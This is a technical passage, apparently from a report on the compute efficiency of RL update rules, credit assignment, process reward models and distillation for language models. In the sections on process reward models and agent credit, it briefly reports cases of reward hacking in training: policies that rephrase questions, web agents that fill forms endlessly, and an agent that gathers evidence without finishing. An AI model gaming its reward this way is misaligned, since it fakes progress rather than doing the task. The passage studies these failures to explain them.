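
In theory, there is little room to improve the update rule itself. In the setting of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, a simple policy gradient without a baseline already achieves the best possible rate, so no other way of calculating the advantage can improve on it. But such results leave out constant factors, and improving the constant by a factor of four would help as much as a year of compute growth.

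## Experiments on the update rule

The policy gradient is exact only for rollouts that the current model generated, but developers rarely train only on those. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so they produce a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model after each one. By the last mini-batch, the model has been updated several times since the rollouts were generated. Most improvements to the update rule address how to correct for this off-policy data, which parts of it to discard, and how far the model may move before it needs fresh rollouts. These improvements have made RL much more stable, but their effect on compute efficiency is harder to establish. Among the best-known methods, only CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, has a reported speed-up that is easy to convert into a compute saving, a factor of about two.

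### PPO and GRPO

The basic correction for off-policy data is the importance ratio,

r = π_new(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the model that generated the rollout and π_new is the model as it now stands. If a token has become twice as likely since then, the old rollouts contain it half as often as fresh ones would, so the update counts it double. Very large ratios make this correction noisy, and nothing in it stops the model from moving far away from the policy that produced the data.

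Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits that movement. For each token it maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and ε is usually 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest limit. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than it was at generation, raising it further no longer increases this quantity, so its gradient is zero.

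PPO calculates advantages with a value network, a second model that predicts the expected reward from each point in a rollout. This network is usually about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes it and goes back to the simple baseline, the mean reward of a group of attempts at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

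It then applies PPO's clipped formula to every token, averages over the tokens of each rollout, and averages the results over the group.

Take again a model that solves a problem in two of eight attempts. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Suppose a correct attempt contains a token that had a probability of 0.10 at generation:

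- If earlier mini-batches have raised the probability to 0.11, the ratio is 1.1 and the token's term is 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.90. The update pushes the probability up further.
- If they have raised it to 0.13, the clipped term (1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08) is smaller than the unclipped one (2.25). The formula selects the clipped term, which is constant, so the token has no effect on the update.
- If they have lowered it to 0.07, the formula selects the unclipped term, and the update can still push the probability back up.

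On the first mini-batch every ratio is 1, and the rule is just the ordinary policy gradient.

DeepSeek emphasised that GRPO needs less memory, but it also needs less arithmetic. By the usual approximation, generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. A value network of the same size adds 6 more, so removing it, as GRPO does, cuts the total from 14 to 8, a saving of up to 1.75x. The saving in chip-hours is smaller because generation uses chips less fully than training. The calculation also ignores any difference in how much the two methods learn from each rollout.

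### DAPO and Dr. GRPO

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Under plain GRPO, the model's attempts at a problem soon became almost identical, a failure known as entropy collapse. The researchers attributed this partly to clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has no effective upper limit, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They raised the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. The change is modest, since the rare token can still rise only to 0.0128. If every batch moved it exactly to the limit, it would need 16 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 before.

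DAPO also changes how the loss averages over tokens, giving every token in the group equal weight. GRPO averages within each attempt first, so a token in a 10,000-token attempt counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token attempt. As a result, long, repetitive nonsense incurs little penalty per token, and the model learns less from good long solutions. DAPO also drops GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model (the KL penalty), treats overlong answers differently, and filters out problems that the model always solves or always fails.

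The ByteDance team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 maths problems. Each step sampled 16 attempts at each of 512 problems and made 16 updates from these 8,192 rollouts. On AIME 2024, plain GRPO scored 30% and the full recipe 50%. When the researchers added the changes one at a time, asymmetric clipping contributed 2 points and token-level averaging 1, while the handling of overlong answers contributed 9 and problem filtering 8. The order may affect these numbers, but changes to the update rule itself seem to account for a small part of the gain.

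In its best-known result, DAPO beat DeepSeek's own RL run on the same base model, which scored 47%, in half as many training steps. This does not give a compute-equivalent gain of 2x, because the two companies used different data and software, and a DAPO step includes extra rollouts to replace the filtered problems. DeepSeek had also used GRPO, nominally the same algorithm as DAPO's baseline, but scored 17 points higher than that baseline. This gap is nearly as large as the 20 points gained from all of DAPO's changes together.

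Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced two biases to the divisions in GRPO's formula. Dividing by a rollout's length gives long wrong answers a weaker penalty per token than short ones, so the model learns to make its wrong answers longer. Many researchers had taken the growing length of answers as a sign of deeper reasoning. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives extra weight to problems that the model solves or fails nearly every time. In a group of eight attempts, a problem with one correct attempt gets 1.5 times the weight of a problem with four.

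Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. Dr. GRPO therefore uses fewer tokens per step, and the saving depends on how many tokens go into wrong answers. If wrong answers made up half of all tokens and became half as long, the model would generate a quarter fewer tokens. That would be a compute-equivalent gain of 1.33x if compute is proportional to length. They also found the length bias in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they checked, although PPO's formula does not contain it.

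### GSPO and CISPO

The next two methods came from developers of large mixture-of-experts models, which are known for numerical problems (see the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In such a model, a small change in the weights can change which sub-networks, or experts, process a token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that each update of a 48-layer Qwen model changed about 10% of the experts it selected for the same rollout. This made the token ratios fluctuate drastically. Training with GRPO often collapsed, and going back to an earlier checkpoint with new settings did not rescue it.

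Their method, GSPO, uses a single ratio for the whole rollout y:

s = ( π_new(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/|y|)

Here |y| is the number of tokens, so s is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips entire rollouts according to s. Because s varies far less than the individual token ratios, its limits are much narrower, at 0.9997 and 1.0004 in Alibaba's experiments. In a correct rollout of 1,000 tokens, a single token that doubles in probability raises s to 1.0007, which is enough to exclude the whole rollout. In a rollout of 10,000 tokens, the same change raises s only to 1.00007.

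Zheng and colleagues tested GSPO on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, making four updates from each batch. They compared it with GRPO, for which they tuned the clipping range and added Routing Replay, which makes the updated model reuse the experts selected for the old rollout. GSPO did not need Routing Replay. At equal compute, GSPO had better training accuracy and better scores on AIME 2024 and two coding benchmarks, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The paper gives learning curves but does not state how much less compute GSPO needs to match GRPO, so the result does not provide a compute-equivalent gain.

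Alibaba's researchers attribute GSPO's improvement to calculating the ratio for the whole rollout. They argue that a ratio for one sampled token cannot correct the distribution it came from and only adds noise, whereas a ratio for the rollout matches the unit that earns the reward. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) casts doubt on this explanation. It compared two versions of GSPO on maths problems, one of which kept the clipping but left the ratio out of the gradient, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. This is unsurprising with clipping limits as narrow as Alibaba's, because multiplying a gradient by 1.0004 hardly changes it. The benefit seems to come from discarding whole rollouts whose ratios have drifted too far.

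MiniMax took nearly the opposite approach and kept every token. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), its researchers noticed that clipping was removing words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", with which a model starts to question its own reasoning. The base model rarely used these words, so even a small increase in their probability produced a large ratio. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates from each batch, and after the first of them clipping often excluded these words from the rest. CISPO limits the weight of a token but never removes its gradient:

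gradient = min(r, c) · A · ∇ log π(token)

where c is the cap. With a cap of 2, a token in a correct attempt whose ratio has reached 3 still contributes with a weight of 2. Under PPO it would contribute nothing.

MiniMax compared the methods by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's maths dataset. CISPO matched DAPO's score on AIME 2024 in half the steps. This comparison is better controlled than DAPO's own, because both runs used the same base model, data, problem filtering and length penalty. If a step takes the same compute under both methods, the compute-equivalent gain is 2x at that score, equal to six months of compute growth at 4x a year. But rollout lengths may have differed, which would change the compute per step, and the figure comes from one experiment and one benchmark.

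### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even with fresh rollouts, importance ratios are rarely exactly 1. Developers generate rollouts with software built for speed and calculate gradients with different software. Both use the same weights but perform the operations differently, so their rounding errors differ. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the problem to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most developers use. BF16 covers a huge range of values, but only coarsely. The next number it can store after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, an older 16-bit format.

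These errors accumulate over a rollout. If each token's probability carries a random error of 1%, the probability of a 10,000-token rollout will typically be wrong by a factor of nearly three. This biases the update, because the rollouts are sampled from the generating program's probabilities while the gradient is computed from the training program's. The mismatch can also grow during training. In the runs that collapsed, it rose beforehand, until one program sometimes gave a token a probability near 0 and the other gave the same token a probability near 1.

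To test how numerical precision affects different update rules, Qi and colleagues selected 1,460 MATH problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to bring training accuracy on these problems close to 100%. In BF16, GRPO (with Dr. GRPO's corrections) peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. A capped token-level correction for the mismatch only delayed the collapse. A correction that accepts or rejects whole rollouts was stable but slow, and levelled off at 95%. With both programs in FP16, a simple policy gradient with importance weights reached 99% and scored 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the best stable method in BF16.

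Switching to FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller and took only a few lines of code. It also made the update rules almost indistinguishable from one another, so much of the apparent difference between them may come from how well they tolerate rounding errors. FP16 also helped in training a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but it may be harder to use at the largest scale because values can exceed its narrower range. Developers who move to 8-bit formats for speed will lose precision again.

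MiniMax had run into the same problem while training M1, whose reward did not grow at first. Its engineers traced the error to the output layer. Calculating that layer in 32-bit precision raised the correlation between the two programs' token probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward began to rise. The same fix raised the fitted ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' basic recipe.

Mixture-of-experts models need another fix, because the generating program and the training program can select different experts for the same token. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes R3, a method that makes the training program reuse the generating program's selection. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, GRPO collapsed at step 100, while GRPO with R3 was still stable when the run ended at step 250. The best average score on four maths benchmarks rose from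 23.6% to 26.4% with R3.

### Successors in 2026

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that PPO and its descendants limit the wrong quantity, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. When a token rises from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only 1% of the total probability has moved. PPO does not clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, where the ratio is 0.81, even though 19% has moved. The paper's method, DPPO, limits the change in probability itself.

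They used the same 1,460-problem test to find which updates make training collapse. Starting from an unstable method with no clipping, they blocked only the updates in wrong attempts that took a token's probability more than 0.5 below its value at generation. Blocking these updates, which were at most 0.5% of the total, was enough to keep training stable. Sharply reducing the probability of a likely token may damage what the model learned in pre-training.

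Some of their other results conflict with earlier work. CISPO collapsed in this test and in one of the larger experiments, and capping the ratios made training less stable. DAPO's researchers had loosened only the upper clipping limit. In the DPPO experiments, loosening the lower limit for rare tokens sped up early learning much more than loosening the upper one, but that run's outputs later became less varied and its performance fell. Loosening both limits worked best.

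In five larger experiments, mostly on Qwen models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with asymmetric clipping and reached higher scores. Qi and colleagues show this in learning curves on AIME but do not express it as a multiple of compute. DPPO also makes a smaller saving by comparing the model directly with the generating program's probabilities. The training program does not have to recalculate them, which cuts the compute used for training by about 25%. If training and generation each take half of the total compute, this saving is worth a little over a month of compute growth.

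Other researchers have replaced fixed clipping in different ways:

- *BandPO* (2026) makes the clipping range depend on a token's probability.
- *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) limits the variance of the ratios and has no hard cut-off.
- *OR Else* (2026) replaces the abrupt cut-off with a smooth one. It changes only this term, first in PPO and then in GRPO, which isolates its effect better than most comparisons do.
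- *QUATRO* (2026) adapts the limit to each problem. It reports better pass@k than GRPO-style methods, with an advantage that grows with the number of attempts.
- *HISPO* (2026) calculates ratios for segments of a rollout, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) combines GRPO's token ratios with GSPO's single ratio. Both respond to GSPO's inability to distinguish between parts of the same answer.

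By November 2026, researchers were comparing new methods with stronger baselines. Those in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) include CISPO, as well as a form of PPO clipping that corrects for off-policy data and a method that accepts or rejects entire rollouts.

The developers of open models have not settled on one update rule, and their recipes differ mainly in how they treat off-policy data. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025. MiniMax still used CISPO in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of GRPO with token-level averaging and no KL penalty, two changes that JetBrains considers standard in recent open systems. JetBrains also discards any token whose probability differs too much between the generating and training programs. Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) limits the token ratio both above and below, and takes the old probabilities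 directly from the generating program. DeepSeek kept a KL penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) but corrected a bias in how GRPO estimates it. It also excluded wrong attempts when the current model had drifted too far from the one that generated them, which fits the finding that a few updates on wrong attempts cause most of the instability.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Researchers usually tune their new method carefully but often run the baseline with settings from an earlier paper. There seems to be no systematic study of how much this inflates gains in RL for language models, but the examples suggest that the effect could be large. In the FP16 experiments, GRPO's peak accuracy differed by 11 points between two software frameworks, and Qi and colleagues had to fix a bug in one of the frameworks before they started. Even a careful researcher who downloads a standard baseline may therefore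 be comparing a new method with a faulty implementation.

Most of the runs are also small. Liu and colleagues trained their best 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight A100 chips, or 216 chip-hours. Those chips could perform at most about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in that time, roughly 2,500 times fewer than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL stage. MiniMax's full run for M1 took three weeks on 512 H800 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours. Stability over a few hundred chip-hours is weak evidence of stability over hundreds of thousands. Khatri and colleagues found that some design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 chip-hours, and that methods that perform best at small compute budgets can fall behind at larger ones.

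The choice of model and benchmark adds further uncertainty. Most of these experiments train Qwen models on maths and report scores on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Averaging over 32 attempts reduces sampling noise, but the result still depends on those 30 problems. Liu and colleagues found that one Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 38% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 27% with Qwen's own prompt template. With such a template, RL may improve scores partly by recovering abilities that the template had suppressed. An update rule that recovers them sooner will look more efficient, even if it is no better at producing new ones.

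These comparisons are better at identifying faults than at measuring efficiency. If GRPO collapses at 73% and a repaired version reaches 99%, the compute-equivalent gain at 99% is infinite, but developers can make that repair only once. The update rules in the FP16 test performed about equally well once the mismatch was nearly gone, which suggests that little further gain remains when the data is almost on-policy. That test used a small model and made only four updates from each batch, so the choice of rule may matter more in large runs that train on older rollouts.

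## Experiments on credit assignment and denser feedback

Most of the update rules above give every token of an attempt the same advantage. Many researchers have tried to replace that single number with feedback on individual steps, turns or tokens. The best-documented savings are about 1.5x to 3x when the feedback comes from measuring the model's own chance of success. Savings of 10x or more come from copying a model that is already better at the task, which helps a developer catch up but does much less for one who is already ahead. Two methods published in January 2026 seemed to offer similar savings without a better model, but they did badly in a replication that October.

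### One wrong step in 10,000 tokens

Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution in 100 steps. The first 59 steps are sound, step 60 drops a minus sign, and the remaining steps follow correctly from the wrong number. If two of the eight attempts in the group succeeded, GRPO gives this failed attempt an advantage of −0.58 on all 10,000 tokens. The update pushes down the probability of the 59 sound steps as well as the faulty one.

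More precise feedback would track the model's chance of success at each step of the solution. Suppose this chance is 25% at the start, rises to 60% by step 59, falls to 5% at step 60 and ends at zero. A step's advantage is the change it causes in this chance, so the 59 sound steps together get +0.35, step 60 gets −0.55, and the later steps together get −0.05. These sum to −0.25, which is the advantage of the whole attempt before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

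The undeserved penalties on sound steps average out over many rollouts, but until then they add noise to the gradient. In the simplest case, where only one of 100 steps matters and the steps contribute independent noise of similar size, perfect credit assignment would reduce the variance of the gradient 100-fold, and the model would need up to 100 times fewer rollouts. Actual savings have been far smaller, partly because measuring each step's contribution also takes resources.

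### Restarting from the middle of a solution

The most direct way to measure the chance of success at some point in a solution is to restart generation from there several times and count the successes. This is hard in most RL environments, which can only reset to the beginning, but a language model can continue from any piece of text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) sampled nine continuations from each step and used their average reward as the value of that step, without training on the continuations themselves.

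They first checked how well PPO's value network does this job. The network looked well trained by the standard measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. But when they gave it five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one barely more often than chance for most of the training run. This may explain why GRPO could drop the value network with so little loss in performance.

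VinePPO changed only how values were estimated and kept the settings tuned for PPO. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer with a 7-billion-parameter one. The extra generation made each step up to five times slower for the small model and twice as slow for the larger one. On the same hardware, VinePPO still reached that accuracy 3.0x and 1.51x faster, respectively, equivalent to about nine and a half and three and a half months of compute growth at 4x a year. It also had higher test accuracy for a given training accuracy, which is useful if hard problems are scarce.

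These savings in time may not mean fewer operations. If a solution has ten steps, nine continuations from the start of each step contain about as many tokens as 50 full solutions. By the usual approximation, each rollout then needs nearly eight times as many operations as in PPO. A ninefold reduction in training steps would just offset that increase, but a 2.8-fold reduction would not. The slowdown in hours was smaller because the chips can generate many short continuations in parallel.

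The compute required also grows quickly with length. For the 10,000-token solution with 100 steps, nine continuations per step would take about 4.5 million tokens, or 450 full solutions. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) reduces this by estimating values only at the boundaries of longer segments. Five segments with nine continuations each would take as many tokens as 27 full solutions. The method then assigns each segment's advantage only to a few critical tokens, where the outcome is most likely to have changed. The paper still describes the compute for this form of sampling as manageable mainly for short reasoning.

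Other researchers have returned to learned value networks, trying to improve them or reduce the computation they need. *TPPO* (2026) has the network represent the chance of success as a sum of contributions on a log-odds scale, and needs no extra rollouts. *VETTA* (2026) trains a small network, built from only the early layers of the starting model, to estimate values for individual tokens and for an agent's whole turns. If such a network could rank steps as well as VinePPO does, it would eliminate nearly all the computation used for continuations.

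### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that scores the steps of a solution. It needs only one pass over the text, but it has to be trained first. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how the training data has become cheaper. The early dataset PRM800K relied on people to judge each step, and the cost of their work was the bottleneck. Math-Shepherd (2024) replaced them with the method that VinePPO uses, which generates continuations from each step and counts how many succeed. With Math-Shepherd, a developer runs these continuations once, to train the PRM, rather than throughout the RL run. More recent work has found that labels from a language model acting as a judge are better than those from continuations.

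An implicit PRM needs no step labels. Developers train a model only on whether whole solutions are right, then score each token by how much more likely it is under that model than under a reference model. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trained such models on 33,000 maths instructions with eight solutions each, and found that adding step-level labels brought no further improvement. However, it tested the scores by using them to choose the best of several finished answers, which gives little evidence of how much faster a model would learn from them. PRIME, described in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), uses implicit scores in RL and keeps updating the scorer from outcome rewards as the policy changes.

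The main objection to PRMs is that a model in training can learn to collect step rewards without solving the problem. How easily it can do so depends on what the scores measure. Suppose a PRM scores each step by the chance that a strong model would solve the problem from there. If that chance starts at 90%, restating the question earns 0.9, and restating it ten times earns 9. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) reports that rewards of this kind from strong models produced policies that only rephrased the question. The paper instead rewards each step for the change in the chance of success, so restating the question earns nothing.

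Summing step scores creates a similar problem even when most of the scores are accurate. If a solution has steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, adding a few harmless steps raises the total and hides the bad one. PURE, another method in the same survey, uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so extra steps cannot raise the result. But *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a PRM is still a learned model that can be biased or badly calibrated, while a good checking program is hard to fool. Most recent methods therefore keep the outcome reward and use step scores only as a supplement.

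### Paying for the scorer

A PRM also takes compute that could have gone into more rollouts or more training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides an RL run's compute into generating rollouts, updating the policy and evaluating rewards. It compares runs with roughly equal budgets that trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using LoRA adapters. With rewards from simple rules, the 3-billion-parameter runs that reached the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute for updates. With rewards from a 7-billion-parameter PRM, the best runs used about 44% for updates.

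Wilhelm and Kao caution that this does not mean a model needs less training when it has a PRM. Their accounting formula produces nearly the same shift by itself. For each token, generation with the 3-billion-parameter policy takes about 6 billion operations and an adapter update about 15.5 billion, so updates make up 72% of the total. Scoring the token with the PRM adds 14 billion, which lowers the share of updates to 44% even if the training does not change. Each rollout then takes about 65% more compute, so the PRM has to cut the number of rollouts by a factor of 1.65 to keep total compute the same.

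There is little sign that the PRM improved accuracy. The best PRM run averaged 71.4% on two maths benchmarks, against 70.8% for the best run with a plain right-or-wrong reward. The test used 250 problems from each benchmark, so the difference is three problems.

The shares of 72% and 44% are a poor guide for frontier training. Wilhelm and Kao's experiments used one model family, two attempts per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per attempt. Their budgets, labelled as 1.1 to 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, were tens of millions of times smaller than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1's RL stage. Even within this setting, a constant predicted the rewards in the first set of runs better than any curve based on the share of updates. Wilhelm and Kao also present the work as relevant to robotics, but they tested no robot tasks.

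Their accounting method also applies at other scales, but the result differs. A 7-billion-parameter PRM would add well under 1% to the compute needed to train all the weights of a 700-billion-parameter policy. But a PRM that small may be unable to judge the larger model's work, and one as large as the policy would add about 25%.

### Credit for each turn of an agent

Agents that call tools have the most to gain from better credit assignment, because they may make dozens of searches, file edits or page visits before receiving a single outcome reward. Their work also divides naturally into turns, each made up of an action and its result. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng et al., 2026) used these turns to train search agents that could make up to 60 tool calls before answering.

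After each turn, they measured how likely a frozen copy of the starting model would be to give the correct answer, based on everything the agent had found so far. Let d be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, plus a small constant. The credit for turn k is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

where dₖ is the gap before the turn and dₖ₊₁ the gap after it. A search that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, and a repeated search that finds nothing new earns zero. The credits over a whole attempt depend only on the first and last gaps, so the agent cannot gain by adding pointless turns. In the actual training runs, each turn also received part of the credit for the next two, because a search often pays off only when the agent opens one of its results. This weakens the guarantee against padding slightly. Tao and colleagues added the result, with a small weight, to GRPO's usual outcome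 advantage.

Trained with the same data, tools and outcome reward, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 34.0% on four search benchmarks with TRACE, compared with 29.5% with GRPO. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the averages were 38.1% and 32.5%. Three of the benchmarks used the live web, although the agents had trained only on a fixed collection of documents. These are among the strongest controlled results for long agent tasks, but they come from single training runs.

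The gain in speed is harder to judge. On one benchmark, the larger model scored higher after 160 steps of TRACE than after 200 steps of a method using outcome rewards alone, so it needed at least 20% fewer steps. But the frozen model's pass over each transcript adds perhaps 25% to the compute, which would cancel a 20% saving. TRACE also made the agents use longer sequences of tool calls earlier in training, which could add further compute. The better evidence for TRACE is that its training reward levelled off higher, which suggests that it raised the maximum performance that training can reach.

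Turn-level credit can also hurt performance. When Tao and colleagues gave it too much weight, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus, one of the four benchmarks, fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Spreading credit over too many later turns lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%. GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, did worse than GRPO at both model sizes, possibly because search agents seldom return to exactly the same state. TRACE needs a short answer that is known in advance, so it is unclear how to apply it to writing a large program, where many different results would be correct.

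Agents can exploit step rewards too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on RL, describes web agents that earned rewards by filling in form fields forever without submitting the form. Giving the step rewards only when the whole task succeeded stopped this, but then a new model, which always failed, got no feedback.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) shows how the problem can develop during a run. The researchers trained a video-editing agent with a PRM that rewarded behaviour such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the result. After the 30th update, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and the agent often gathered evidence without committing to a final edit. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The final score on three types of task was 0.568, compared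 with 0.559 for outcome rewards alone, so the step rewards had added almost nothing by the end.

### Learning from a better model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher grades each token. The advantage of a token is

A = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. The teacher only reads the attempt, so the method needs no extra generation. But a 32-billion-parameter teacher uses about as many operations to read a token as an 8-billion-parameter student uses to generate it and train on it.

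On-policy distillation saves the most compute of any method here. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites results from Alibaba in which RL took a small Qwen3 model from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point reached 74.4% in 1,800. Taken at face value, getting a higher score in a tenth of the GPU hours would be equivalent to at least 20 months of compute growth. But these figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

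A second experiment by Thinking Machines Lab helps show the effect of that omission. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute than the RL run. But producing the teacher required that RL run, so the two stages together took 101% to 102% of the compute of RL alone.

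Their explanation is that RL spends most of its compute searching for good strategies, and that teaching a strategy takes little compute once it is found. If so, distillation speeds up developers who are behind far more than those in the lead. Any developer with access to a strong model's weights can use it as a teacher, but the developer of the best model has no better one to learn from.

Leading developers can still benefit when they have several models to train. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate experts in areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks, then combined them into a single model through on-policy distillation, without an outside teacher. A developer who needs the same skill in five models of similar ability could do the RL once and distil it into the other four. If each distillation cost 2% as much as the RL, the total cost would be 1.08 RL runs instead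 of five. Researchers have also begun to transfer the changes that RL makes in a small model to a larger one, which could let developers do the expensive search on the smaller model.

### Models that teach themselves

Self-distillation is meant to provide a teacher's feedback without a better model. It relies on mistakes often being easier to recognise afterwards, especially with an error message or a correct solution. The teacher is the same model as the student, but with this extra information in its prompt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as an alternative when a stronger teacher is unavailable or too expensive. If it worked well, it would answer the objection that distillation cannot advance the frontier.

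*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) introduced a method of this kind called SDPO. If a program fails because line 73 divides by zero, for example, SDPO runs the model on the original attempt again with that error message in the prompt, and recalculates the probability of every token. Tokens that are now less likely get a negative advantage, and the rest of the program is mostly left alone. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, SDPO puts that solution in the prompt as well. The only extra computation is this second pass, which is much faster than generating new text.

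On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with a well-tuned version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generations. It worked better on larger models, and the student eventually outperformed its original teacher, even though the teacher had access to the feedback. SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into a single number for each attempt, so part of the gain came from the information in the error messages rather than from credit assignment.

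A 4x saving with little overhead would be worth almost a year of compute growth. But Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, pointed out that the coding experiment had trained and tested the model on the same problems, holding back only half of the test cases for each one. They reproduced the original gains, then repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and testing. After 200 steps, accuracy on the unseen problems had changed as follows:

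| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

Even on the training problems, SDPO's lead was temporary for the two Qwen models. It was ahead at step 80, where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps. In science, the two methods ended with similar accuracy on the subject used for training, but SDPO lowered average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it slightly.

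Adhinarta and colleagues also tested OPSD, the method from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), in which the teacher has the reference solution to a maths problem. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought. In the original experiments, the teacher used this mode and the student did not. On three maths competitions, an 8-billion-parameter student answering without thinking mode improved from 19.3% to 33.1%. It reached 33.2% when the teacher had the solution to a different problem, and 44.6% when the teacher had no solution. The student was therefore learning to write out its reasoning at length, and the solutions contributed nothing.

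To find out why these methods generalise poorly, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each method's first update and the direction that would most improve results on unseen problems. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match, and a negative value means that the update points partly the wrong way. For Qwen3-8B on coding, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO's updates were also far more consistent from run to run. Collecting more rollouts corrects the noise in outcome-reward updates, but it doesn't correct self-distillation's updates, which consistently point in a different direction from the one that would help most.

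Other studies have found similar problems. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-distillation lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms for models that already reason at length. One possible reason is that a teacher model that is given the answer doesn't need words such as "wait" or "perhaps", so its feedback discourages the student from checking its work.

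It is also doubtful that larger models are better at teaching themselves, although the SDPO results suggested they are. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested whether a model with the solution in its prompt could choose better ways to continue from about 150 places where an attempt had gone wrong. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's choices raised the success rate from 57% to 63%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the rate rose by less than one percentage point, and with an 8-billion-parameter model it fell by about one.

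The replication covered only two methods, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and researchers have since proposed several changes. Some keep GRPO's outcome advantage and use the teacher only to adjust each token's weight. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) instead generates attempts with the extra information in the prompt, then trains on them with ordinary rewards. The extra information helps the model find successful attempts, and the checking program still determines which ones are reinforced.

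## Experiments on exploration

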